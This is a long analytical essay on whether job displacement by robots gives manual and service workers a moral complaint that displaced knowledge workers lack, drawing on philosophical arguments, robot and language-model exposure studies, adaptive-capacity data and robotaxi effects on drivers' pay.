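# Does replacing manual and service workers with robots raise its own moral question?

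## The question, and five ways the two groups of workers might differ

Machines have been taking over human work for centuries, and people have argued for about as long over what the workers who lose out can fairly claim. The argument has come back because two kinds of machine are now replacing people at once. Robots, physical machines that sense their surroundings and act in them without continuous human control, have begun to drive cars and clean floors. Software, above all the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, has begun to write programs and reports. Displacement means losing a job, hours or pay because a machine now does the work. Manual and service workers, such as drivers, cleaners, pickers and dockworkers, earn their living mainly by physical work or in-person service. Knowledge workers, such as programmers, writers, analysts and clerks, work mainly with information.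 Some people think displacement raises a moral question of its own when it happens to manual and service workers rather than knowledge workers.

Suppose an airport buys scrubbing robots and dismisses a cleaner, while an insurer subscribes to a coding system and dismisses a programmer who maintained its billing software. Both did their jobs well, and both leave with a month's pay. Does the cleaner have a complaint that the programmer lacks?

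The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* draws a similar line, between automation that replaces muscle and automation that replaces thought, but for another purpose. Software is very cheap to copy, so replacing thought may upset the labour market more. That is a point about speed and scale, and it gives no reason to think that either worker has the better complaint. The case for the cleaner needs an argument, which runs roughly like this:

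1. Losing work to a machine harms the person who loses it.
2. The harm gives that person a further complaint, beyond the loss itself, if she had no part in building the technology, gets little of what it yields, has poor means of recovering, had no say in the decision, or was badly off already.
3. Manual and service workers usually fit that description, and knowledge workers usually do not.
4. So displacing manual and service workers raises a moral question that displacing knowledge workers does not.

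Premise 1 mostly holds. In *Structural unemployment and structural injustice*, the philosopher Wong (2025) lists money trouble, psychological strain and a drop in social standing among the effects of long unemployment. Wong also grants that some displaced workers retire early or otherwise end up no worse off.

Premise 2 groups together five grounds that may not support the conclusion equally. A ground might give the cleaner a different *kind* of complaint, one that the programmer does not have at all and that probably calls for a different remedy. Or it might only make the cleaner's complaint more serious than the programmer's, as a $500 debt is more serious than a $50 debt. The conclusion requires a difference in kind. The word "usually" weakens premise 3, because a ground can be sound and still apply to people because they are poor, older or not in a union, whatever kind of work they do.

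### A part in building it

If this ground worked, the two groups would differ in kind. Someone who helps make a thing, knowing its purpose, has little standing to complain when it serves that purpose. The cleaner did not help make the robot that replaces her. But "having a part" can mean designing the technology, supplying the data it learned from, or owning or funding it, and whether the groups differ depends on which is meant.

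Design takes the complaint away from only the small number of engineers who worked on the technology, and leaves nearly all knowledge workers in the same position as the cleaner. The insurer's programmer has never worked on a language model. He shares a job title with people who have, but that is a weak reason to hold anything against him. Nobody would tell a nurse to keep quiet about a bad drug because other people in medicine developed it.

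The use of people's work as training data points the other way. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models creators whose existing work continues to train the AI that replaces their sales. These creators help to build the AI, but people can do that without knowing or agreeing, and when they do, it adds to their complaint. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that AI systems use intellectual property without credit or payment even where the training is lawful. If the coding system learned from programs that the man at the insurer once published, he has a grievance that the cleaner lacks, unless somebody filmed her at work to train the robot.

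Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, observes that public money paid for much AI research, so taxes on low earners helped to fund it. Nye is addressing libertarians, who regard taxation for anything beyond a minimal state as a kind of theft, and argues that on their own view the state or the high earners who now benefit owe vulnerable workers restitution. This does not separate the cleaner from the programmer, who also paid tax and probably paid more. Ownership does separate some people, since a programmer with shares in the firm that sells the coding system loses a wage but gains a dividend. But a cleaner could hold the same shares, and a programmer without shares is in the same position as a cleaner without them.

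Defenders of premise 3 sometimes argue that manual workers deserve something because they had no part in AI, and sometimes that they deserve something because their taxes or recorded movements went into it. Both can be true of one person, since she may have designed nothing and still have paid taxes or supplied data. But defenders have to keep the two arguments separate, because the first supports protecting her from other people's project and the second supports giving her a share of it.

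### Who gets the gains

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* argues that firms that replace workers with AI keep the productivity gain, while much of the cost falls on the workers and on public budgets, which lose revenue because there is no payroll tax on machines. It is easier to see what might be unfair about this if we separate, as economists do, two ideas that people tend to confuse in public debate.

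The owner of an office block pays ten cleaners $20,000 a year each, or $200,000 in total. Robots will do the same work for $50,000 a year, saving the owner $150,000. The cleaners find other jobs at $12,000, so each loses $8,000 a year and together they lose $80,000. The owner could repay that loss and still gain $70,000 a year. The change therefore passes the test of *potential compensation*, which economists also call the Kaldor–Hicks test, because the winners gain enough to repay the losers, whether or not they do. *Actual compensation* is the money the cleaners receive, which is zero if the owner keeps everything.

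Real cases can look just as lopsided. Wong cites the economists Jaravel and Sager, who estimate that trade with China raised American consumers' purchasing power by $411,464 for each job it displaced, in industries where the average job paid about $40,000 a year. They concluded that the gain could compensate every displaced worker. Wong objects that the people who lost the jobs were unlikely to be the ones who gained most, if they gained at all.

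Defenders of automation answer that the gains do spread in time. *In Praise of Job Destruction*, an essay defending job-destroying technology, including robots, gives farming as an example. Over 90% of people farmed in the Middle Ages and under 5% do now, yet there is more food and no mass unemployment. This history is hard to dispute, but the essay also concedes that an improvement confined to one industry is more likely to leave particular people in it worse off, "possibly even in the long term". A general rise in prosperity that takes two generations compensates some people, but it comes too late for a cleaner who is already 58.

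This difference is mostly one of degree, since an uncompensated loss is bigger than a partly compensated one. It is a difference of kind only for someone who thinks it wrong in itself to make one person bear a loss for another's gain, and the insurer did that to the programmer too. The difference also doesn't match the division between manual and mental work very well. Wong quotes the economist David Autor's 2015 finding that wage gains had gone disproportionately to the top and bottom of the skill distribution. The people who missed out were in the middle, which includes clerks as well as machine operators.

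Paying people does not necessarily protect their work, either. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* models a creator who, without compensation, has to sell content to stay on a platform. Once she gets a share of the revenue from AI-generated content, she can stay while selling less of her own. The platform may then steer more customers to the AI, and she can end up earning more while doing less of her own work.

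### Recovering, having a say, and starting from behind

Adaptive capacity is a worker's ability to get through a job loss, which depends on savings, age, transferable skills and nearby openings. Parr (2022), in *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, expects low- and medium-skilled workers to suffer most from automation because their jobs are easier to automate, and because they are less employable and have little saved, so even a short spell out of work can be devastating. The rise of software that writes software has weakened the first reason, but the point about savings would hold even if the cleaner were less likely than the programmer to be displaced. Parr adds that a person's skills depend largely on luck in native talent, family, school and neighbourhood, so it isn't enough to tell the cleaner that she should have learned to code.

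This is a good reason to distinguish the two groups, though the difference appears to be one of degree. Losing a job does more harm to someone without savings or other support. That vulnerability is also more closely tied to savings and age than to occupation. A 61-year-old programmer in a town with one employer may be worse off than a 25-year-old cleaner in a city short of cleaners. How far the two groups differ on average is an empirical question.

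Having no say looks more like a difference in kind, because money does not fix it. Someone whose employer ignored her can accept a generous payment and still object to how the decision was made; the remedy for that is consultation or a vote. Wong observes that many workers have no meaningful control over how fast automation comes or where. This applies equally to the insurer's programmer and the cleaner. Workers who do have a say tend to get it through a union or a scarce skill, and some of the best organised are manual workers.

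The two groups may also differ in how badly off they already are. The best-known principle here is John Rawls's difference principle, which accepts social and economic inequalities only if they do as much as possible for the least advantaged. Automation can satisfy it. According to Parr, a defender would have to show that the machines bring economic gains otherwise out of reach, that these gains make up for the losses of the worst off, and that the worst off could not get a larger share without shrinking the gains. In many cases, Parr doubts that these conditions hold. The principle also gives poor guidance on what to do next. A government that can afford either retraining or higher benefits for displaced workers has to weigh a position at work against a higher income, and the principle provides no way to compare them.

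Poverty makes a loss matter more, but this is again a difference of degree. Below some level of poverty, the difference may become one of kind. Nye defends a proviso on property under which people who can easily give others what they need to escape destitution are not entitled to refuse, if their holdings go back to an acquisition that left those others without enough. Under this proviso, a destitute manual or service worker has a claim on what the rich hold, not just a stronger call on their sympathy, but a destitute programmer has the same claim.

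### The view that only loss and need matter

Someone could accept everything so far and draw the obvious conclusion that we should ignore occupations. When a river floods two houses, rescuers don't consider what the owners do for a living. Arnet (2023), in an essay on that year's writers' strike, suggests responding to rapid technological unemployment more as we respond to disasters. Workers cannot reasonably foresee every major change in the labour market, and many philosophers think society owes some help to people who suffer from what they could not control. Arnet had writers in mind, but the same reasoning applies to cleaners.

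Parr offers a way to apply this view. Parr argues that government should provide roughly the cover people would buy if they all had the same sum to spend on insurance and knew the average risk of losing work to a machine, but not their own risk. According to Parr, this would include retraining and policies to create new jobs as well as cash benefits. A worker's occupation matters only insofar as it affects the size of the risk and of the loss. Parr does not even assume that losing a job to a machine differs morally from losing it to a recession or to foreign trade.

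This position is strong, and probably right about how much help a person should get, but it is less convincing about who should provide it. The airport chose to buy the robots and profits from them, whereas nobody decides to cause a flood. Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, raises a related objection to the idea that a welfare state settles the matter: if taxpayers in general compensate the loser, those who caused the loss pay no more than anybody else. Wong places less blame on firms. Following the political theorist Iris Marion Young, Wong classes large-scale involuntary unemployment of this sort as a structural injustice, in which ordinary people and companies, acting within accepted rules, together deprive some people and enrich others. Everyone who keeps the process going shares a responsibility to repair it, though nobody in particular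 is to blame.

A harder case for the need-only view involves two cleaners who have the same wage, savings and rent, and who lose their jobs to the same robot. One of them wore a camera for a year, unpaid, and her recordings were used to train the robot. If only loss and need count, the two have identical claims, which seems wrong. A defender of the view can reply that the cleaner who wore the camera is owed money for her data, and would be owed it even if she had kept her job. But then what developers and employers owe depends on her contribution as well as on need.

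### The view that competition wrongs nobody

The other opposing view goes further and holds that neither the cleaner nor the programmer has a complaint against anyone. Loss through competition harms a person only through prices and demand, as when customers choose a cheaper rival. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. Endörfer calls the severe cases "market harms" and gives the example of Ann, who lives by selling apples until a company sets up next to her and sells good, cheap pears. Ann is ruined, though nobody cheated her or touched her apples. By contrast, a drug company that dumps waste in a river and damages the livers of villagers downstream harms them physically, not through prices and demand.

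The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom Endörfer quotes, gives a case even closer to the subject. A lacemaker has a cupboardful of lace ready for tomorrow's market. This afternoon somebody invents a machine that cheaply makes lace only an expert could tell from hers. The inventor has harmed her but, Thomson thinks, has plainly infringed none of her rights. *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* notes that lawyers call damage to someone's interests *damnum* and a wrong *injuria*. John Stuart Mill took the same view as Thomson in *On Liberty* in 1859, writing that society "admits no right, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to be spared this kind of suffering.

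There are reasons to think Ann has no right against competition. If she had one, the pear company would have it too, and her own stall would violate it. A right to customers would be even harder to defend, since someone would have to make people buy apples. The airport cleaner is an employee, not a rival stallholder, but even Wong, who opposes abandoning displaced workers, agrees that firms have no basic duty to keep their existing workers and that workers have no inherent right to a job with a particular employer. If that is so, replacing the cleaner with a robot is much like changing suppliers.

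One could object that such losses are not always matched by gains to others. In a perfectly competitive market, buyers gain what sellers lose when a price falls. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a market where the losses don't balance out in this way, because workers are also customers. If displaced workers end up earning less than before, their lost spending hurts every firm, and each of *N* firms bears only 1/*N* of the damage from its own layoffs. With ten firms, one that destroys $100 of demand loses only $10 itself, so all of them automate too much. (If displaced workers went on to earn more, firms would automate too little, but on the paper's reading of past episodes, they have earned less.) This is a real objection to the claim that competition needs no correction, but it gives the cleaner no personal complaint, and it would apply equally to laying off programmers.

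Endörfer challenges the moral claim directly, starting with efficiency. In one example, Alice enjoys breaking legs and values the chance to break Bob's at $50. Bob values his legs at $60, so he pays her $51 to leave him alone. The bargain is efficient, and both are better off than if she had broken his legs. It is also outrageous, so efficiency cannot be what makes a harm acceptable. A natural objection is that Bob has a right to his legs, while Ann has no right to her customers. Endörfer replies that whether a scheme of property rights is just depends partly on how badly off people can end up under it, and that a scheme under which Ann starves is suspect. This argument is weaker than the one about legs, because a defender of markets can agree that nobody should starve and conclude that Ann needs a welfare state but has no complaint against the pear company. *The Moral Status of Pecuniary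 Externalities*, a direct reply to Endörfer, finds no reason in these arguments for moral concern about such losses and would leave them alone until someone produces a better argument. Endörfer claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

Endörfer's best reply concerns consent. Friedrich Hayek held that people who have "agreed to play the game" and profited from it must accept the result when it goes against them. But staying put is poor evidence of agreement. The villagers did not consent to the poisoned river by failing to move, and Ann did not consent to ruin by failing to switch to lemons. Perhaps consent means instead that a rational person would have joined the market because she could expect to come out ahead. Endörfer accepts this for the sake of argument, but replies that whether she could expect this depends on her savings. A bad year would not ruin someone with savings, but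 someone without them has to count destitution among the possible outcomes and may not be able to agree on those terms at all.

If that is right, poor means of recovery can do more than strengthen a worker's complaint. Below some level of savings, a worker has not given the consent that was supposed to excuse the harm, and the loss becomes morally more like the poisoned river. Of the five grounds, this one comes closest to the difference in kind that the argument needs. But it depends on a worker's finances, not on whether the work is manual. A cleaner who owns her flat outright may well have consented, while a programmer three months into a first job, with debts and no savings, may not have.

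## Which workers robots and language models can replace, and what job loss costs them

Economists can measure two of the five grounds: how well a worker can recover from losing a job, and how badly off she was beforehand. Neither supports the cleaner's case much unless a robot can do her job and costs no more than she does, because otherwise she would not lose her job to it.

A job's *exposure* to a technology is the share of its tasks that the technology can do. A highly exposed occupation can keep all its workers for decades because the machine is too expensive or because customers or regulators don't want it.

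### What robots can do, and at what price

In September 2026 Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude language models, published an index of how exposed American jobs are to robots. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) counts self-driving cars and warehouse machines as robots, as well as humanoids. The method has four steps, some of whose details come from a Korean news report, 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*:

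1. The researchers took about 19,000 tasks from some 900 occupations and picked out the physical ones, which fill 46% of all working time.
2. They judged whether today's robots can do each physical task, and in what surroundings. Some robots work only in a place designed for them, such as an assembly line. Others manage in a fairly orderly place such as a warehouse, or in an unpredictable one such as a road.
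3. They added up the results, giving more weight to tasks that take longer and to occupations that employ more people. Robots can do 74% of physical work, and 74% of 46% is 34% of all working hours.
4. They compared what the robot costs with what the person costs. Robots were competitive for 0.3% of job tasks.

The drop from 34% to 0.3% is less surprising when we consider a whole job. Suppose the airport cleaner spends five hours of an eight-hour shift on open floors, two in the toilets and one clearing tables. If robots can do only the floors, five-eighths of her time is exposed, but the airport still needs somebody for the other three hours. Anthropic also found that robots can do most of their tasks only in limited settings, and automating the work around a task can be the expensive part. In 최's example, a robot with cameras can weld, but automating the rest of the job, such as moving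 large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as employing a person. By contrast, robots can do 97% of the work in packing, one of the occupations where they already compete on cost.

Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, the competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Prices would by then have fallen by roughly 70%. The forecast is very sensitive to the rate, since if mass production cut prices by 10% a year instead, the same fall would take about 12 years. The first price cuts would have little effect, though. According to 최, a 20% fall would raise the share only to 0.8%. A national average can also hide large losses in one trade or city, and some drivers already report losing pay to robotaxis.

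Workers exposed to robots are more often male, less educated and lower paid than other workers. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, while nursing and general repair are not, because today's robots can do little of that work even under tightly controlled conditions.

Anthropic sells AI, which gives it an interest in how people think about AI and jobs, so a second estimate from researchers without that interest is useful. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, used a different method. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects or moving over terrain, and 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity. A language model then rated how closely each capability is related to each ability, from 0 to 4, and they averaged 20 ratings for each of the 832 pairs. An occupation's exposure is the average score of the abilities it requires, weighted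 by their importance to the job.

They too found that exposure is higher in occupations with lower wages and educational requirements. Of 774 occupations, heavy-truck drivers ranked 7th for exposure and cleaners of vehicles and equipment 13th, with bus drivers also in the top 20. University teachers filled most of the bottom 20. Airline pilots, who ranked 14th, are one exception to the pattern on pay.

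This study agrees with Anthropic about which workers are exposed. But Sartor and colleagues left out prices, regulation and the limits of current machines, and they describe their scores as an upper bound on where automation could affect work. Their study therefore cannot confirm the cost figures, the 0.3% and the 40 years, which depend on Anthropic's analysis alone.

Language models affect a different set of people. Anthropic measured exposure to them by combining what the models could do in theory with data on how people use Claude. The most exposed workers were more likely to be older, female, more educated and higher paid, according to *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's report by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Here too, exposure is an imperfect guide to what happens at work. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American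 workers, found that exposure scores explain only part of the variation in who uses the technology. In most occupations where anyone uses it, fewer than half of the workers do.

The workers robots can replace earn less on average than those language models can replace, so the averages support the cleaner's defenders on the question of pay. But low pay is only one of the things that can make it hard to cope with losing a job.

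### What losing a job costs

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews three decades of research on job loss, most of it on plant closures and mass layoffs. Displaced workers can earn less for more than ten years, their incomes can stay unstable for 15 to 20, and they face a higher risk of death. These studies cover job loss from many causes, and nothing in them suggests that workers recover faster when they are replaced by machines.

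Savings reduce financial distress after a job loss, but they help mainly by giving people longer to search for work. It is less clear whether people with savings end up with better pay. One study in the review found that severance worth two months' earnings lengthened people's search but brought no economically significant gain in wages. There is stronger evidence that money helps people find secure jobs. Displacement cut workers' chances of holding a permanent job by 19% within a year and by 12% after five years, but the drop was much smaller for those who received a lump sum. The payment's effect was about twice as large for people who were short of cash.

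Americans aged 55 to 64 who lost a job were 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35 to 44. In another study, older workers lost more than twice as much in earnings as younger ones. People in thinly populated areas also lose more, since they have fewer employers nearby.

The evidence on education is mixed. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages while high-school dropouts lost 3%, because the graduates had more training that was useful only to their old employer. A Swedish study found the opposite. If the first result is right, the programmer may well lose a larger share of his pay than the cleaner. The cleaner could still be worse off, because someone who earns $100,000 and has savings can take a 20% cut and keep his home, while 3% of a cleaner's wage may be all she has left at the end of the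 month.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, come closest to isolating technology's role. They used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2017 to measure how much employers in each American occupation had increased their demand for computer and software skills, then compared this with the change in earnings of people who had lost jobs in those occupations. Technological change accounted for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. New technology can lower a worker's later earnings even when a machine didn't take her job. For example, a bookkeeper might lose her job when her firm goes bankrupt, then find that other bookkeeping jobs now require software she has never used. She moves to work that fits her existing skills but pays less.

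How much a displaced worker loses depends heavily on the job they find next. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which displaced workers who moved to more demanding jobs caught up with their expected earnings within seven years, while those who moved to less demanding ones never did. A cleaner whose employer buys robots can take a similar job in another building if it still employs cleaners. Once most buildings use robots, she is in the same position as the bookkeeper, with few similar jobs to move to.

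### Clerks, programmers and cleaners on one scale

Manning and Aguirre combine savings, skills, location and age into an index of adaptive capacity. It covers 356 occupations and 95.9% of the American workforce. For each occupation they take:

- the net liquid wealth of the median worker, which leaves out home, business and vehicle equity and subtracts unsecured debt;
- how closely its skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or growing;
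- how densely jobs of all kinds are packed into the areas where its workers are found;
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which counts against it.

They measure each of the four in standard deviations from the average, then take the unweighted mean. Suppose an occupation is 1 standard deviation below average on wealth, 0.5 below on skills, 0.3 above on density and exactly average on age. Its mean is (−1 − 0.5 + 0.3 + 0) ÷ 4, or −0.3. They then convert the mean into a rank between 0 and 1. In an occupation that scores 0.14, the average worker is better placed than 14% of American workers.

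*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares these adaptive capacity scores with each occupation's exposure to language models. The two tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.50, and of the four components of capacity, wealth has the strongest link to exposure, at 0.59. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in occupations that rank in the bottom quarter for capacity. Most of these people do clerical and administrative work, and 86% are women.

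The highly exposed occupations differ enormously in Manning and Aguirre's figures:

| Occupation | Exposure to language models | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 0.14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50% | 0.22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 0.23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 0.30 | 965,000 |
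| Software testers | 60% | 0.97 | 200,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 0.99 | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 1.00 | 385,000 |

The third premise of the cleaner's argument is that knowledge workers can usually look after themselves. That fairly describes the marketing manager. But clerks are also knowledge workers, and they lack the programmer's savings. A general secretary is better placed to cope than only about one in seven American workers.

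The group averages allow a rough comparison between administrative support workers and manual and service workers. The 56.9 million professional and managerial workers average 0.73, and the 17.8 million administrative support workers average 0.36. Because the scores are ranks, the whole workforce must average about 0.5. The remaining workers, roughly 70 million people including drivers, cleaners, labourers, cooks and sales staff, must therefore average about 0.35, nearly the same as administrative support workers.

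Some manual workers are better placed than the group average of 0.35 suggests. Manning and Aguirre found that the occupations with low exposure to language models and high adaptive capacity are mostly skilled manual trades, such as electricians and firefighters. Since these trades raise the average, other occupations in the group must fall well below it. Computer programmers rank only in the middle of the highly exposed occupations in adaptive capacity. They have savings, but their skills are specialised or their workforce is older. The insurer's programmer, who has spent years maintaining one firm's billing software, may be a good example.

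Premise 3 is therefore partly right about recovery. Manual and service workers seem less well equipped to get through a job loss than professionals and managers. But if that gives cleaners a special claim, secretaries have one too, and electricians probably don't. Endörfer's argument that people without savings may never have consented to the risks of the market would also cover millions of office workers.

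The index has two limitations. First, Manning and Aguirre pair adaptive capacity with exposure to language models, not robots, so their count of 6.1 million leaves out truck drivers with no savings, even if a robot could do the driving well. Using exposure to robots would probably add many men to the group, which is now mostly women. Second, the scores are averages for whole occupations. Manning and colleagues compare a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has varied experience with a 56-year-old network architect who has spent an entire career at one small company in a smaller market. Both get the same high score, although the younger one is much better placed to adapt.

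The research behind the index also mostly concerns isolated job losses, where one plant closes while the rest of the economy carries on. If robots displaced most drivers within a few years, a driver's transferable skills would be worth less, because thousands of others with the same skills would be applying for the same jobs. Manning and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which suggests that the speed of automation may matter as much as who is exposed, at least for people with only one trade.

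### The people nobody hires

The best-known evidence that language models are already affecting employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month.

The study found no sign of widespread job displacement across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the less exposed ones grew by about 10%. Employment in the more exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace, at 89% of its starting level instead of 110%. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and has grown steadily. (Earlier versions of the study gave figures of 13% and 16%, which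 were calculated differently to adjust for shocks to individual firms.) Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they control for the education that each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the pattern is stronger in the ADP records than in national surveys. But the pattern persists when they leave out technology firms and computer jobs. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks in place of a worker, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly to assist one. That difference is hard to explain by interest rates or remote work. AI probably explains part of the gap, though we can't tell from the study how much.

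Employers opened the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, rather than by dismissing those they had. This complicates the moral argument, which began with two people who lose their jobs. A 23-year-old who never gets a first job as a programmer has lost no job, hours or pay, so she isn't displaced in the usual sense. She can't name an employer who let her go, and she may not know that she would once have found a post. Yet she may be worse off than a 40-year-old who is dismissed with a month's pay and has 15 years of experience to show the next employer.

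Something similar happened when German factories brought in robots. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) compared German local labour markets whose industries had taken up many industrial robots between 1994 and 2014 with those whose industries had taken up few. Robots had no effect on total employment. Manufacturing lost jobs, about two per robot and 275,000 overall according to an earlier version of the study, but business services gained enough to make up for them. Workers already in manufacturing were no more likely to lose their jobs, and many switched to a different occupation at the same workplace. The loss in manufacturing came entirely from fewer openings for young people entering the labour market.

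American workers fared worse. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007, estimating each area's robot numbers from its mix of industries. Something else, such as a slump or a boom, might have affected both local robot purchases and employment, so they relied on how fast the same industries had adopted robots in Europe. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. American industry added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so these figures give a rough idea of the total effect.

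Those numbers are modest for a whole country, but they were far larger in places that depended on heavily automated industries such as car making. Anthropic also reports that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in American jobs with greater exposure to robots than in other jobs.

German factory workers probably kept their jobs partly because of strong unions and works councils, through which employees have a say in how a firm is run, although the two studies alone cannot establish this. If so, having a say protected existing workers, and the harm fell on people who had not yet been hired. The effect of robots on manual workers would also depend a good deal on how employers introduce the robots.

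All this evidence comes from industrial robots, which mostly welded, painted and lifted in factories, so it hardly covers cleaning and in-person service. A cleaner who works for dozens of small employers has no works council to find her another post, so the American results may be the better guide to what she can expect. But even those results come from machines that did a narrow set of tasks in places laid out for them. A robot that could do most of what people do by hand might leave displaced workers fewer jobs to move to.

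### How many humanoids are at work

People who worry about robots replacing workers tend to picture humanoids, machines with a roughly human shape that could in principle take over any physical job without the workplace being rebuilt. Sales are the closest available guide to how many humanoids were doing paid work in late 2026, but they are a poor one because a buyer may want the machine for research or for show.

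The investor Palihapitiya (2026) reports in *Physical AI* that in October 2026 Tesla announced early production of its Optimus humanoid on a line designed for a million machines a year. At full speed, about 2,700 a day, the line would match the world's 2025 sales of full-size humanoids in under three days, so those sales came to no more than roughly 8,200. The United States alone has some 145 million workers. Many more humanoids may have been sold during 2026, but sales are weak evidence of useful work. Sartor and colleagues wrote in October that humanoids had yet to show they could contribute to meaningful manipulation tasks, and such tasks make up much of what cleaners and pickers do.

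Investors disagree about whether humanoids will ever be the main way to automate physical work. Palihapitiya contrasts Elon Musk's plans for the humanoid robot Optimus with those of Travis Kalanick, whose company Atoms has raised $1.7 billion. Kalanick thinks humanoids suit "low-scale tasks in human environments" and that industry needs machines built for one job. The evidence supports Kalanick for now, because a cleaner or driver who lost work to a robot in 2026 most likely lost it to a robotic floor scrubber or a self-driving car.

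## Robotaxis and the drivers they compete with

A robotaxi carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The world's commercial fleet more than doubled during 2025, to about 8,000 cars in roughly 20 cities, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). Most of the business is in China and the United States.

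The best-known American robotaxi operator is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In late October 2026 it ran in 15 American cities and was preparing to open in London and Tokyo, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). On 2 December the ride-hailing app Uber began fully driverless rides in Las Vegas with Motional, a Hyundai company, according to *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026).

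Waymo doesn't publish the size of its fleets, but Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates, reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), add up to more than 3,600 cars, over half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. California's regulator does publish ride counts. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, up 50% on a year earlier. If a full-time driver gives 15 rides a day, five days a week, it would take about 4,800 drivers to provide those rides. Some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus or stayed at home, so the number of jobs at stake is probably lower.

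Robotaxi rides still cost more than ordinary ride-hailing in both countries, though Salvador notes that the gap has narrowed. This supports the view that losing work to a better machine wrongs nobody, because many passengers evidently prefer the robot even at a higher price. But the robot's owner doesn't depend on those fares. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and other ventures, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. A driver who may not be able to get through one bad month is competing with a firm whose investors can bear losses for years.

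### What has happened to drivers' pay

The most useful figures come from Gridwise, a company that tracks the earnings of app drivers. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* gives Gridwise's results for four cities with robotaxis. Between July 2024 and July 2025, hourly pay fell in all four cities but rose by 1.0% nationally. The table compares these changes with more recent estimates of robotaxis' share of spending on rides. The estimates are by YipitData, a market research firm, and Darth Sahara (2026) reported them in *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*.

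| City | Change in drivers' hourly pay | Gap from the national change | Robotaxis' share of booking value |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −7.9 points | 15% |
| Austin | −5.3% | −6.3 points | – |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −5.7 points | 15% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −4.8 points | 16% |

Later Gridwise reports show a similar pattern. In five metropolitan areas with robotaxis, drivers completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour in the last quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Quartz. Tidmarsh (2026) reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that drivers in Los Angeles have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived.

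Drivers describe much larger losses. Some in Austin told The Rideshare Guy that their earnings had fallen by 30–40% in a year. The Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union says its members have had lower pay, longer waits and fewer fares since Waymo came to the city in June 2025. But *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Liza Ramsey, who put the union's case to the city council, said the union had no hard data. She relied on widespread complaints from drivers, who share screenshots of their earnings in a group chat. Such a chat is likely to attract drivers who have had a bad week, but an average can hide heavy losses among those who work mainly in the districts that robotaxis serve.

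Even the measured falls may have other causes. Uber and Lyft were cutting drivers' bonuses across the country, and more people driving would also mean fewer trips each. In Los Angeles, protests reduced Waymo's ridership in the summer of 2025, and they could well have hurt human drivers' business in July, the month Gridwise used. Robotaxis have their largest share in Phoenix, yet pay fell least there, perhaps because Waymo had already served the city for years. A one-year change in pay should depend on how fast robotaxis grew that year rather than on their total number.

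To separate these causes, researchers would need Uber's and Lyft's trip records, including each driver's hours online, fares, bonuses and location, and the number of drivers working at the time. They could then compare neighbourhoods just inside a robotaxi zone with those just outside it, before and after the launch. This comparison would probably understate the harm, because drivers who lose fares inside the zone move outside it and compete with the drivers already there. Researchers would also have to count the people who gave up driving, since hourly pay can hold steady for those who stay even as the number of drivers falls.

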